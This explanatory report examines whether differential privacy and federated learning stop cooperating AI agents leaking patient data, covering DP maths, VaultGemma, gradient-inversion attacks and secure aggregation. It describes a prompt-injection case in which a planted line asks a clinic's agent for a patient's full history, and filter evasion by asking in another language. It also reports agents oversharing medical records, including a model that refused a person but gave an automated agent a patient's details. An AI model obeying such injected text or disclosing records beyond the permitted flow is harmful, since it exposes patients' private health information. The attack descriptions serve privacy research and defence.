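# Do differential privacy and federated learning stop information leaking between cooperating AI agents?

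## What would it mean to keep cooperating agents' information apart?

Differential privacy and federated learning are two of the main technical methods for learning from personal data without exposing the people it describes. Researchers developed both for statistics and for training models. AI agents instead use personal data to book appointments, ask for approvals and negotiate on people's behalf, and in doing so they pass information to agents run by other organisations. Whether the two methods help there depends on where the private information is held while agents work together, and on how strictly one wants to keep it apart.

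### Agents and the ways they pass information on

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools, memory and messages. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

An agent's output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text the model has before it at that moment. The context includes the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, documents, the messages so far, and the result of every tool call. A conventional booking program sends the fields its programmer chose, whereas a language model composes each message from its context. Once an agent has opened a patient's file to check a phone number,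 any word it writes may therefore depend on any line of the file.

Long tasks outgrow an agent's context window, and Anthropic describes three remedies, all of which put private material somewhere new. The agent can summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, or write notes to a file and read them later. It can also give part of the work to sub-agents, each of which returns a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

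*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that may hold private information and that interact through direct channels or by changing a shared environment. Google published an open standard for direct messages between organisations, Agent2Agent (A2A), in 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how it works. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and address. Another agent opens a task with it, the two exchange messages made of text, files or structured data, and the task ends with a product such as a document. Neither agent sees the other's tools, memory, model or plan. This limits only what the recipient can access, and the sender can still write anything into a message.

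Information can also leave through tools, since whoever runs an outside tool receives the text that the agent sends to it. Agents inside one organisation often share a memory too, which *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes as a store of intermediate reasoning and observations. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) reviewed several popular frameworks for building such systems and found few internal barriers. In MetaGPT, every agent sees every role's messages, and in AutoGPT, any step can read any stored data. The AgentLeak benchmark tracks seven routes by which private data can travel: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs and saved files.

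### A clinic, a hospital and an insurer

Suppose a clinic recommends a knee replacement to a patient with arthritis. The clinic's agent holds the patient's full record. It asks a hospital's scheduling agent for an appointment and asks an insurer's agent to approve payment. Each part of this example has a real counterpart. Zocdoc, an American booking service, opened its appointments to AI agents in October 2026, according to Hughes's *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (2026). PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes health insurers using AI in deciding which treatments to approve in advance.

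The two recipients need different things:

| Fact in the clinic's record | Does the hospital's scheduling agent need it? | Does the insurer's agent need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes, or a member number |
| Preferred days and times | Yes | No |
| Proposed procedure | Yes, to find the right slot | Yes |
| Knee diagnosis | No | Yes |
| X-ray results, treatments that failed | No | Yes, if the policy requires them |
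| Current treatment for depression | No | No |
| Social Security number | No | No |

The hospital column follows El Yagoubi and colleagues, who hold that a scheduling agent needs a patient's name and appointment preferences but no diagnosis history. The insurer column follows HL7's *Da Vinci Prior Authorization Support (PAS) FHIR IG*, a guide from a standards body for health data. The guide lists diagnoses, test results, and unsuccessful past treatments among the evidence an insurer may ask for. It also allows for attestation, in which the clinic confirms that evidence is in the record without sending it. The clinic could therefore send only a confirmation for some of the insurer's "yes" entries.

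American law sets a somewhat different limit. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), generally limits disclosures to what the purpose requires, including what the clinic sends the insurer. The limit does not apply to disclosures to a health care provider for treatment. The clinic may therefore send the hospital's surgeon the entire record, which the surgeon may well want, although the hospital's scheduling agent has no use for it.

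A permitted flow is a disclosure that the task and the principal's wishes allow, to a named recipient and for a named purpose. The idea comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting where someone first shared the information. *NeuroFilter* (2026) turns this idea into a function that takes an attribute and the recipient's role and returns "allowed" or "not allowed". The table above is a small example of such a function.

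People who draw up such tables will disagree about what to include. In a test scenario from *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), a hospital's agent discusses a claim with an insurance agent, and the list of appropriate facts includes the patient's "current conditions". Taken literally, that phrase covers the depression. Under version 2.1 of the HL7 guide, the clinic sends only what is reasonably relevant to the decision, which excludes the depression.

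### Where the private data sits

Private data can be in a model's weights if the model trained on it, in the updates that participants send one another during joint training, and in the context at run time. Differential privacy began as a way to protect published results. In machine learning, it usually limits how much the trained weights depend on any one record. In federated learning, participants train a shared model by sending updates to it, so their raw records can stay where they are.

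Neither differential privacy nor federated learning was designed to protect information in an agent's context. Suppose the clinic, the hospital and the insurer had trained a common model with both methods and made no mistakes. The clinic's agent would still open the patient's record to do its job, the full record would enter its context, and its next message to the insurer would draw on it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise observe that federated learning secures training among cooperating participants but does not cover free-form interaction between agents. Researchers have since tried to extend differential privacy to text in the context, but that is a separate method with its own drawbacks.

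### Noninterference, and why cooperation needs something weaker

The strictest standard for keeping parties apart comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They modelled a computer system as a machine on which users issue commands and from which each user sees some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the one group does changes what the other group sees. To check this, take any sequence of commands *w*, delete every command that came from group G, and compare. G does not interfere with group H if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in H,

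view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w* without G's commands).

A group is isolated when the condition holds in both directions, so that, in their words, "nothing can flow in or out".

Now let G be the clinic's agent and H the hospital's. The booking request is one of the clinic's commands. The hospital's agent must see the same thing whether or not those commands are deleted, so the request can never reach it. Perfect isolation is easy to achieve here, but it prevents the agents from booking the patient's appointment.

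*AgentSecBench* (2026) defines noninterference in a way that suits privacy better, as the requirement that a change in a protected input must not affect an observable output. This at least allows the agents to communicate. But if the whole record is protected, changing the procedure from a knee replacement to a hernia repair must not change the message to the insurer, and no insurer could make a decision from such a message.

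Goguen and Meseguer already allowed for exceptions. Under a policy they called channel control, two groups may communicate only through a specified set of commands. This helps less with language-model agents, because an A2A connection is a single approved channel and a paragraph of English sent through it can include the depression as easily as the X-ray results, so the exception has to specify what content may be sent.

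For a given recipient, let allowed(*r*) stand for the facts in record *r* that the recipient may have. A workable requirement for agents is then:

if allowed(*r*) = allowed(*r*′), then Pr(*v* | *r*) = Pr(*v* | *r*′) for every *v*.

Here *r* and *r*′ are two possible records, and *v* is anything the recipient might observe. The condition concerns probabilities because language models choose their words partly at random. *AgentSecBench* builds on the same idea with what it calls an allowed leakage function. Agents are isolated from each other when one learns nothing about another's private information beyond what it is allowed to learn.

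Suppose two patients have the same knee problem, test results and insurer, but one is also being treated for depression. Keeping the depression private would mean that the insurer's agent is just as likely to receive any given message about one patient as about the other. Mentioning the depression would break this condition, and so would a more guarded tone or a reply delayed while the sending agent decided what to omit. Differential privacy relaxes this very demanding standard by letting the probabilities differ by a bounded amount, which is one reason to think the method might transfer to agents.

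The condition does not stop an agent from inferring forbidden facts from permitted ones. The table denies the scheduling agent the diagnosis but allows it the procedure, and "knee replacement" suggests arthritis to anyone who knows a little medicine. Goguen and Meseguer expressly set this problem aside. Whoever writes the table therefore has to consider what each permitted fact could reveal.

Most practical tests check for something weaker than the formula. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak when the text in a channel closely resembles a forbidden field. This catches the word "depression" in a message to the insurer, but could easily miss a message that is worded differently because the patient has depression and never mentions it.

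Keeping records in place is a weaker protection still. *Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (Vaughan and Vaughan, 2025) describes a prototype much like the running example, with agents for a clinic, an insurer and a specialist network on three separate systems. No agent can read another organisation's files. The clinic's agent sends a short summary of symptoms, functional limits, earlier treatment and the proposed procedure, with a coded token in place of the patient's identity. But every summary is a function of the local data, as the paper's notation shows, so a summary that mentioned depression would disclose it even though no file left the clinic. The prototype was tested only in basic functional runs on synthetic records, which show that the workflow is feasible but not how much information would leak.

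### Careless senders, curious recipients and malicious ones

A careless sender discloses too much even though nobody is attacking it. El Yagoubi and colleagues audited healthcare workflows and found a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. In an example from *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), a model refused a request for a patient's details, but handed over the name, date of birth, diagnosis, insurance number and more when told that the recipient was an automated agent. The data, privacy policy and request were otherwise the same. This single pair of responses gives no rate, but it suggests that a model's caution with people may not carry over to other agents.

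*Loose Lips* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks, including AgentLeak, for testing whether an adversary can extract data while neglecting what cooperating agents with memory leak by accident. This is a little unfair to AgentLeak, because its lowest threat level has no adversary.

A curious recipient follows the rules, sending no trick messages and breaking into nothing, but its operator keeps and analyses whatever arrives. Cryptographers call such a party "honest but curious". Vaughan and Vaughan's prototype makes its token with a keyed hash, a function that scrambles the patient's ID with a secret key. The same patient always gets the same token, so a curious insurer could link every request about that patient over the years. The insurer also has to find the token in its own enrolment table to check coverage. The specialists receive no token, so the scheme protects the patient better from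 them than from the insurer.

Recipients that follow the rules can also ask for more than they need. Under the HHS guidance, a clinic may rely on another covered organisation's judgment of the minimum information needed, if that reliance is reasonable. An agent that defers to every such request gives the recipient considerable influence over the table.

A malicious or compromised recipient tries to make the sender break the rules. The usual method is prompt injection, planting instructions in text that an agent will read. *AgentSecBench* explains that this works because the model reads trusted instructions and untrusted text as one sequence, and both affect its next word. For example, the hospital's reply might include a line saying that the booking requires the patient's full history. The hospital itself may be honest, because an attacker can plant text in a web page or document that an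 agent retrieves. El Yagoubi and colleagues include attackers who can do only this, as well as attackers who control a tool or one of the agents.

A filter that removes the word "depression" from outgoing messages would stop some leaks from a careless sender. A curious insurer could still infer the condition from a drug name the filter left in, and a malicious one could ask for the patient's history in another language to get around the filter.

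## What does differential privacy guarantee, and about which data?

Differential privacy (DP) was originally defined for an organisation that holds records on many people and wants to publish statistics without exposing any individual. The definition also applies to other computations, including training a language model, but it protects only the data that someone has designated as the input.

### The definition

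Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the standard form. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset, makes some random choices and returns an output. Let *x* and *y* be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(*x*) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(*y*) ∈ S] + δ.

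The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the random choices inside M, such as coin flips or added noise. S can be any event an observer might care about, such as "the published count is above 40". The inequality must also hold with *x* and *y* swapped, so neither adding nor removing one person's record can make any event much more likely.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. When ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities must be equal, and the definition is the same as the isolation condition for agents, except that the two inputs differ in one record instead of in their forbidden facts.

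Delta (δ) is a small additive allowance, and setting it too high makes the guarantee useless. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describe a procedure that picks one of the *n* people in the data at random and publishes that person's data in full. Each person has only a 1/*n* chance of being picked, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*. A useful δ therefore has to be far smaller than 1/*n*.

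### Randomised response

The simplest private procedure is a survey method from 1965, according to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of the clinic's patients have been treated for depression. Each patient flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, the patient answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the patient flips again and says "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

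A truthful answer then has probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a false one has probability 1/4. Take two neighbouring inputs, a patient who has had the treatment and one who has not:

Pr["yes" | treated] / Pr["yes" | not treated] = (3/4) / (1/4) = 3.

The ratio for "no" is 1/3. The largest ratio in either direction is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

The researcher can still estimate the fraction *p* of patients who had the treatment, because the odds of the coin flips are known. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2, so if 300 of 1,000 patients say yes, the estimate of *p* is 10%. A single "yes" is weak evidence that a patient had the treatment, since most of those 300 answers came from patients who never had it.

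### What an observer can infer

By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees an output multiplies the prior odds between two possibilities by the ratio of the output's probabilities under each. When δ is zero, DP caps that ratio at e^ε:

odds after seeing the output ≤ e^ε × odds before.

An observer's starting odds include everything they already know. A second source of data may change those odds, but under DP it cannot raise the maximum factor by which the output can shift them. Earlier methods, such as deleting names, failed when attackers had a second source. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched "de-identified" medical records to public voter rolls by sex, postcode and birth date, and found the Massachusetts governor's file.

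The table shows the cap for an observer who starts out 50% sure that a patient had the treatment, and for one who starts at 1%.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | From 50%, at most | From 1%, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 3 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Near and Darais report a rough consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, where the evidence is mixed. Because ε limits leakage in the worst case, a system with ε = 10 may leak very little in practice, but its formal guarantee is weak.

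The bound also does not stop someone from using a study's general findings to infer things about an individual. In Dwork and Roth's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, so an insurer that knows a customer smokes will expect higher medical costs. DP does not count this as a leak, because the insurer would have reached the same conclusion if the customer had stayed out of the study. Similarly, a differentially private analysis of a million records might show that patients on a certain drug usually have depression, and an insurer could apply the finding to anyone whose prescription it can see.

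### Repeated releases and repeated secrets

Nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the output alone. If M is (ε, δ)-private and *f* is any function, then *f*(M(*x*)) is also (ε, δ)-private. This is because *f*(M(*x*)) is in S exactly when M(*x*) is in the set of outputs that *f* maps to S, and the definition already covers that set. This property, called post-processing, requires that *f* not use the private data again, a condition that is decisive for agents.

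Privacy loss grows with each analysis of the data. Under basic composition, the ε values add up, as do the δ values, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a combined privacy loss of at most ε = 1. Data holders often set a limit on the total in advance, called a privacy budget. Once it runs out, the system has to refuse further questions, which Near and Darais note may be "extremely problematic".

Simple addition is often too pessimistic, because it assumes that every release reveals as much as it possibly could and that all of them point the same way. Advanced composition uses the fact that this is unlikely. For *k* releases, each ε-private, it gives a total of

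ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1),

at the price of a small extra δ′ that the analyst chooses. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, the total is about 5.9 instead of 10. For ten such releases the formula gives 1.6, which is worse than plain addition, so the saving appears only in long sequences.

Group privacy concerns a secret that appears in several records. If M is ε-private for one record, it is only *k*ε-private for *k* records, because changing *k* records takes *k* single-record steps, each of which can multiply the odds by up to e^ε. If a depression diagnosis appears in ten visit notes and the guarantee is ε = 1 per note, the bound for the diagnosis is ε = 10. Dwork and Roth point out that the savings from advanced composition do not carry over to groups.

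How much protection a person gets depends heavily on what counts as one record. Near and Darais contrast event-level privacy, where neighbouring datasets differ in one event, with user-level privacy, where they differ in all of one person's data. In taxi data, event-level privacy hides a single trip but may reveal where a regular passenger lives. Near and Darais recommend user-level privacy as the default and consider this choice more important, in many ways, than the value of ε.

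### The noise has to be secret and fresh

Two conditions follow from the definition and are easy to overlook when software, as opposed to a statistics office, does the releasing.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds only if the recipient doesn't know the noise. If the researcher in the survey sees a patient's coin flips, they know whether the answer is truthful. If an agent reports a count of 43 and its log records noise of +3, anyone with the log can work out that the true count is 40. To an observer who knows the random choices, every output has probability zero or one, so no finite ε bounds the ratio of probabilities. Computers usually generate noise from a starting number called a seed, so a leaked or guessable seed also reveals the noise.

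The composition rules also assume that each release draws its own independent noise. The probability of seeing both outputs is then the product of their separate probabilities, so the ratios multiply and the epsilons add. Suppose the clinic publishes the number of patients with depression, then the same count without Mr X, and adds the same noise *Z* to both. The two figures might be 41 + *Z* and 40 + *Z*. Subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and reveals Mr X's diagnosis with certainty, although each figure was private on its own. Two copies of an agent that start from the same random seed could reuse noise this way without anyone noticing.

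Sending the same noisy answer twice doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because copying an answer is post-processing. Drawing new noise for the same question does weaken it. A patient who answers the depression survey a hundred times, flipping new coins each time, reveals the truth, because about 75 of the answers will match it.

### Who adds the noise

In central DP, one trusted party collects everyone's true data and adds noise to the results. In local DP, such as randomised response, people add noise to their own data before handing it over, so they don't need to trust the collector.

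Local DP makes results much less accurate. Suppose 10,000 patients take part in the depression survey at ε = ln 3. If a trusted clinic counts the true answers and adds Laplace noise to the total, its count will typically be off by about 1.3 patients. An estimate from randomised response will typically be off by about 87, because each of the 10,000 answers has its own noise. Apple uses local DP to estimate which emojis are popular and, according to Near and Darais, gets useful results only for the most popular ones.

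Local DP suits the clinic, the hospital and the insurer poorly, even though it needs no trusted party and they have none that all three trust with their records. Each of their conversations concerns one patient, so the noise can't be averaged out over many people. An insurer can hardly approve a knee replacement based on replies that are wrong a quarter of the time.

### Training a model with differential privacy

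Training a language model is a computation on a dataset, so the definition applies, with the finished weights as the output. The usual method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced the accounting that made it practical. In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of examples and works out a gradient for each, which is a list of numbers showing how to change the weights so as to fit that example better. It then moves the weights along the average. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

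1. **Clip.** Nothing limits how large one example's gradient can be, so one unusual record could dominate a step. The computer shrinks any gradient *g* longer than a chosen bound *b* to length *b*, by multiplying it by min(1, *b*/‖*g*‖). It has to do so for every example separately, before averaging.
2. **Add noise.** It adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise *Z*, scaled to *b*, so that the presence or absence of any one clipped gradient is hard to detect. In the notation of *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), with weights θ, step size η and batch B, the update is θ ← θ − η(the average of the clipped gradients in B + *Z*).
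3. **Account for the loss.** Every step is a new release about the training data. A program called a privacy accountant tracks the total, using tighter bounds than simple addition.

The accountant gives a much smaller total privacy loss than basic composition, under which a loss of 0.01 per step would add up to ε = 1,000 over 100,000 steps. Random batches also reduce the loss, since any one example is probably absent from a given step. After the last step, post-processing extends the guarantee to the weights and to anything anyone does with them without returning to the training data.

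The noise and clipping in DP-SGD often lower a model's accuracy considerably and can amplify existing biases, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

### VaultGemma and how to read its guarantee

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters. At its release in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained with DP from the start. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

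NIST's guidelines are meant for this kind of statement. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the final version in March. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identifying anyone impossible, a claim buyers need some way to assess. The draft advises readers to look at the unit along with the two numbers.

VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a sequence of text, which has no fixed relation to a person. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, a blog post on the release, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They add that user-level privacy would be better wherever data maps clearly to users. That mapping is often unclear for text because, as Near and Darais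 observe, an email by one person may be about another.

Repetition weakens the guarantee further because the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though most sources contributed fewer than three copies. The group rule gives a passage that occurs in seven sequences a bound of ε = 14, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of up to 1.2 million, and δ rises to about 1 in 8,000.

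These are worst cases, and the measured results look much better. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even counting near-copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model without DP showed some. The test only detects verbatim or near-verbatim copying, so it would miss a private fact that the model had learned and reworded.

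The cost in quality is plain from the scores, which are percentages:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no DP | GPT-2 1.5B, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Part of it is unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe and Gemma 3 used a newer one. The loss of factual recall is expected, though, because DP-SGD treats a fact that appears once in the training data the same way whether it is a patient's diagnosis or the date of a minor battle. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the accuracy of claims in text written by the same two models. VaultGemma scored 43% against 52% on topics in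 AI, and 40% against 50% on science.

A clinic would probably fine-tune an existing model on its own records rather than train one from scratch. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) have since addressed fine-tuning in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that applying DP only during fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, and that the original model may already have memorised other people's data.

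### Why the guarantee stops at the training set

Suppose the clinic does everything right and its agent runs on a model with a tiny ε, at the user level. Let D be the training data, M(D) the trained weights, and *c* the agent's context, which includes the patient's file. The message to the insurer is some function F of the weights and the context. Post-processing gives, for neighbouring training sets D and D′,

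Pr[F(M(D), *c*) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(M(D′), *c*) ∈ S] + δ.

The same context *c* appears on both sides of the inequality, so the inequality limits only how much the message can depend on any one person's training data. To keep the depression private, the clinic would need a limit on how much the message can differ between *c* and *c*′, a context identical except that it omits the depression, and private training provides no such limit.

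A program that ignores its weights and only repeats its context produces output that does not depend on the training data. It therefore satisfies DP for that data with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest possible guarantee, but it would still send the insurer the patient's entire record.

Language models are good at copying from their context, and the clinic needs its agent to copy exactly, since a member number with one wrong digit is useless. Training can also teach a model to be discreet about what it copies, but the model would learn this from the content of the training examples, and the noise in DP-SGD would not help.

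Researchers who study leakage generally distinguish leaks of training data from leaks of context. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, lists DP among the defences against training-data leaks and treats context leaks as a separate problem. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between what a model has memorised and what it repeats from its prompt.

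The context can also leak through a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while reading, if an operator logs or stores them. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, reconstructed 94% of test passages exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2. Adding noise to the hidden states can stop such attacks, but none of the 1,536 forms of Gaussian noise that Bell tested combined even moderate privacy with moderate usefulness. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients during training, not to the hidden states at run time.

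Near and Darais state as a general rule that DP in one release does not reduce the risks of another release from the same data. An agent's message is a separate release, even if the clinic trained the model on the same patient's record.

Private training may even lead to more personal data in the context. VaultGemma's TriviaQA score suggests that it recalls few facts, and a model like that depends more on documents retrieved at run time. If a clinic's agent retrieves patient files, those files are exposed even though the records used in training are protected.

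## What does federated learning keep local, and what still leaves?

In federated learning (FL), participants keep their raw records and share only changes to the model's weights. But those changes depend on the records, and an attacker can often use them to reconstruct the text in those records.

### Federated averaging

Brendan McMahan and colleagues published the standard algorithm, federated averaging, in 2017. Suppose the clinic, the hospital and the insurer want a model that predicts which treatment requests will win approval. A server coordinates them in rounds:

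1. The server sends the current weights θ to the participants it has chosen for the round.
2. Each participant *k* trains on its own records, usually for several steps, and ends up with weights θ_k.
3. Each participant sends the server its update, Δ_k = θ_k − θ.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more records, and adds the average to the old weights.

If participant *k* has *n*_k of the *n* records in total, the last step is

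θ_new = θ + Σ (*n*_k/*n*) Δ_k.

Say the clinic has 200 records, the hospital 500 and the insurer 300, and that local training raises one weight by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. The server raises that weight by 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.46. All three participants receive the new weights in the next round and can work out the average change from them. The server has also seen each participant's own change.

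### Why an update can reveal the data behind it

In the simplest case, anyone who sees the update can recover the training record with one division. Take a linear layer with a single output, which multiplies an input *x* by weights *w* and adds a bias *b*. Its prediction is *w*·*x* + *b*. Let *e* be the error, the prediction minus the correct answer. For the usual squared-error loss, ½*e*², the gradients are

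gradient for *w* = *e* · *x*, gradient for *b* = *e*.

Dividing the first by the second gives *x*.

Suppose the clinic trains on one patient, with *x* = (6, 1, 2). The patient is in their sixties (6), has had treatment for depression (1 for yes), and has tried two treatments that failed (2). With *w* = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and *b* = 0.1, the model predicts 1.5. The insurer approved the request, so the correct answer is 1 and the error is 0.5. The weight gradient is (3, 0.5, 1) and the bias gradient is 0.5. The server divides the first by the second and recovers (6, 1, 2), including the patient's depression treatment. Sending the changed weights after one training step instead of the gradients doesn't prevent this, because the step size multiplies both gradients and cancels in the division.

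Adding a second patient makes the records harder to recover. If the second patient's record is (4, 0, 1) and the insurer refused the request, the error for that patient is 0.8, and the two patients' gradients add up to (6.2, 0.5, 1.8) and 1.3. Dividing the first sum by the second now gives about (4.8, 0.4, 1.4), which matches neither patient's record.

Language models have much wider layers, which undoes much of the blurring. A layer with thousands of outputs has a separate weight gradient for each, and every gradient is a different weighted sum of the same inputs. In a language model those inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens. If a batch contains 100 tokens and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the sums can cover at most 100 of 4,096 independent directions. An attacker can go through the whole vocabulary and check which embeddings lie within those directions,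 and tokens that weren't in the batch almost never do. The check fails once the batch has as many tokens as an embedding has numbers, because the sums may then cover every direction and any token passes.

With some models, the server can learn even more easily which tokens were in the training data. If a model has separate tables for input and output tokens, a training step changes only the rows of the input table whose tokens occurred in the data. If the row for a distinctive piece of a drug's name changes, the server can tell that the piece was in the batch. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, identified 866 of 921 tokens this way, with no false positives.

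### Rebuilding text from updates

Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han published the first of these gradient-inversion attacks in 2019. Their method starts with random data, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until the gradient matches the real one. This worked well on images. Text was harder because one word can't be gradually adjusted into another, and according to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), early attacks on text could recover tokens but not their order. DAGER, an attack from 2024, introduced the vocabulary check for language models and recovered batches of up to 128 sentences almost exactly, as long as the total number of tokens was low enough.

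Several teams have since exceeded that limit. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, computes the gradient of each, and looks for the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed one. Li and Li measured success with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the original text reappears in the right order. Their attack scored 76 and DAGER scored 32 on batches of 16 film reviews with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They also recovered some text from batches of 128 and from updates that participants computed over several local steps.

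Instead of retraining all the weights of a large model, organisations usually freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Adapter training can still leak data, though many people expected it to leak less. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered batches of up to 128 sentences almost perfectly from one kind of adapter. Their attack would not carry over directly to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind. DAGER also struggles with LoRA, because it needs the batch to have no more tokens than the adapter's rank, which is typically between 1 and 64.

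*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes an attack on LoRA itself by a malicious server. The server sends participants an altered starting model whose early layers pass the embeddings through unchanged. The model's altered position markers make each column of the adapter's gradient depend mainly on the token at one chosen position, so the server can recover the text column by column. A participant who inspected the model might notice the changes, but Sami and colleagues point out that people often download models without any formal check.

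The table gives results for attackers who follow the protocol and only analyse what they receive. The third row comes from *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026). ROUGE-1 counts shared tokens, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of tokens.

| Source | Attacker | Model | Text behind the update | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | Server | GPT-J, 6B | 16 film reviews | ROUGE-L 76 |
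| Chen and colleagues | Server | GPT-2, BERT, Qwen2.5 7B, with adapters | Up to 128 sentences | ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 above 99 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Server | Gemma 3, 4B | 1 to 8 passages of 16 tokens | ROUGE-1 92 to 99 |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Another participant | Pythia, 160M | 128 short sentences from four participants | 78% word for word |

These scores come from favourable conditions. Much of the text is very short, unlike a clinical note. When Shrikanth and colleagues varied the text's length, recovery stayed at 100% up to 48 tokens but had fallen sharply by 96, and a third of the sentences the attack accepted at that length were wrong. Recovery also fell towards zero as they mixed in more text.

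Comparisons between attacks are unreliable too. Li and Li report perfect scores for both their own method and DAGER on batches of four short sentences, but Shrikanth and colleagues ran both as baselines and recovered no exact sentences with either. Their smallest test mixed 256 tokens, far more than four short sentences contain, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the evidence is clear enough that an unprotected update should not be treated as anonymous.

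### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation lets it compute that sum without seeing individual updates. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One participant adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel in the total.

In the earlier example, the server raised a weight by 0.46. In hundredths, the clinic contributed 10, the hospital 30 and the insurer 6. They do their sums modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. The clinic and the hospital share the mask 58, the clinic and the insurer 31, and the hospital and the insurer 84.

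| Participant | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 + 58 + 31 | 99 |
| Hospital | 30 − 58 + 84 | 56 |
| Insurer | 6 − 31 − 84 = −109 | 91 |

The server adds 99, 56 and 91 to get 246, then keeps the last two digits, 46. It learns nothing about a participant's contribution from that participant's number alone, because any possible contribution could have produced the same number with some choice of masks. If the insurer disconnected before sending its number, its masks would not cancel, so practical protocols let the remaining participants reconstruct the missing masks.

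The guarantee covers the individual contributions but not their sum. The clinic can subtract its own 10 from the sum and learn that the other two contributed 36 together. If the insurer shares its contribution of 6 with the clinic, the clinic can work out that the hospital contributed 30. With only two participants, each can work out the other's update by subtracting its own.

A dishonest coordinator can deliberately isolate one participant's contribution. Kale (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems*, describes a coordinator that fills a round with participants it controls, plus one target. It subtracts the contributions it knows from the total to get the target's, without breaking any cryptography. Kale recommends a minimum group size and a way for participants to verify how the coordinator chose the group.

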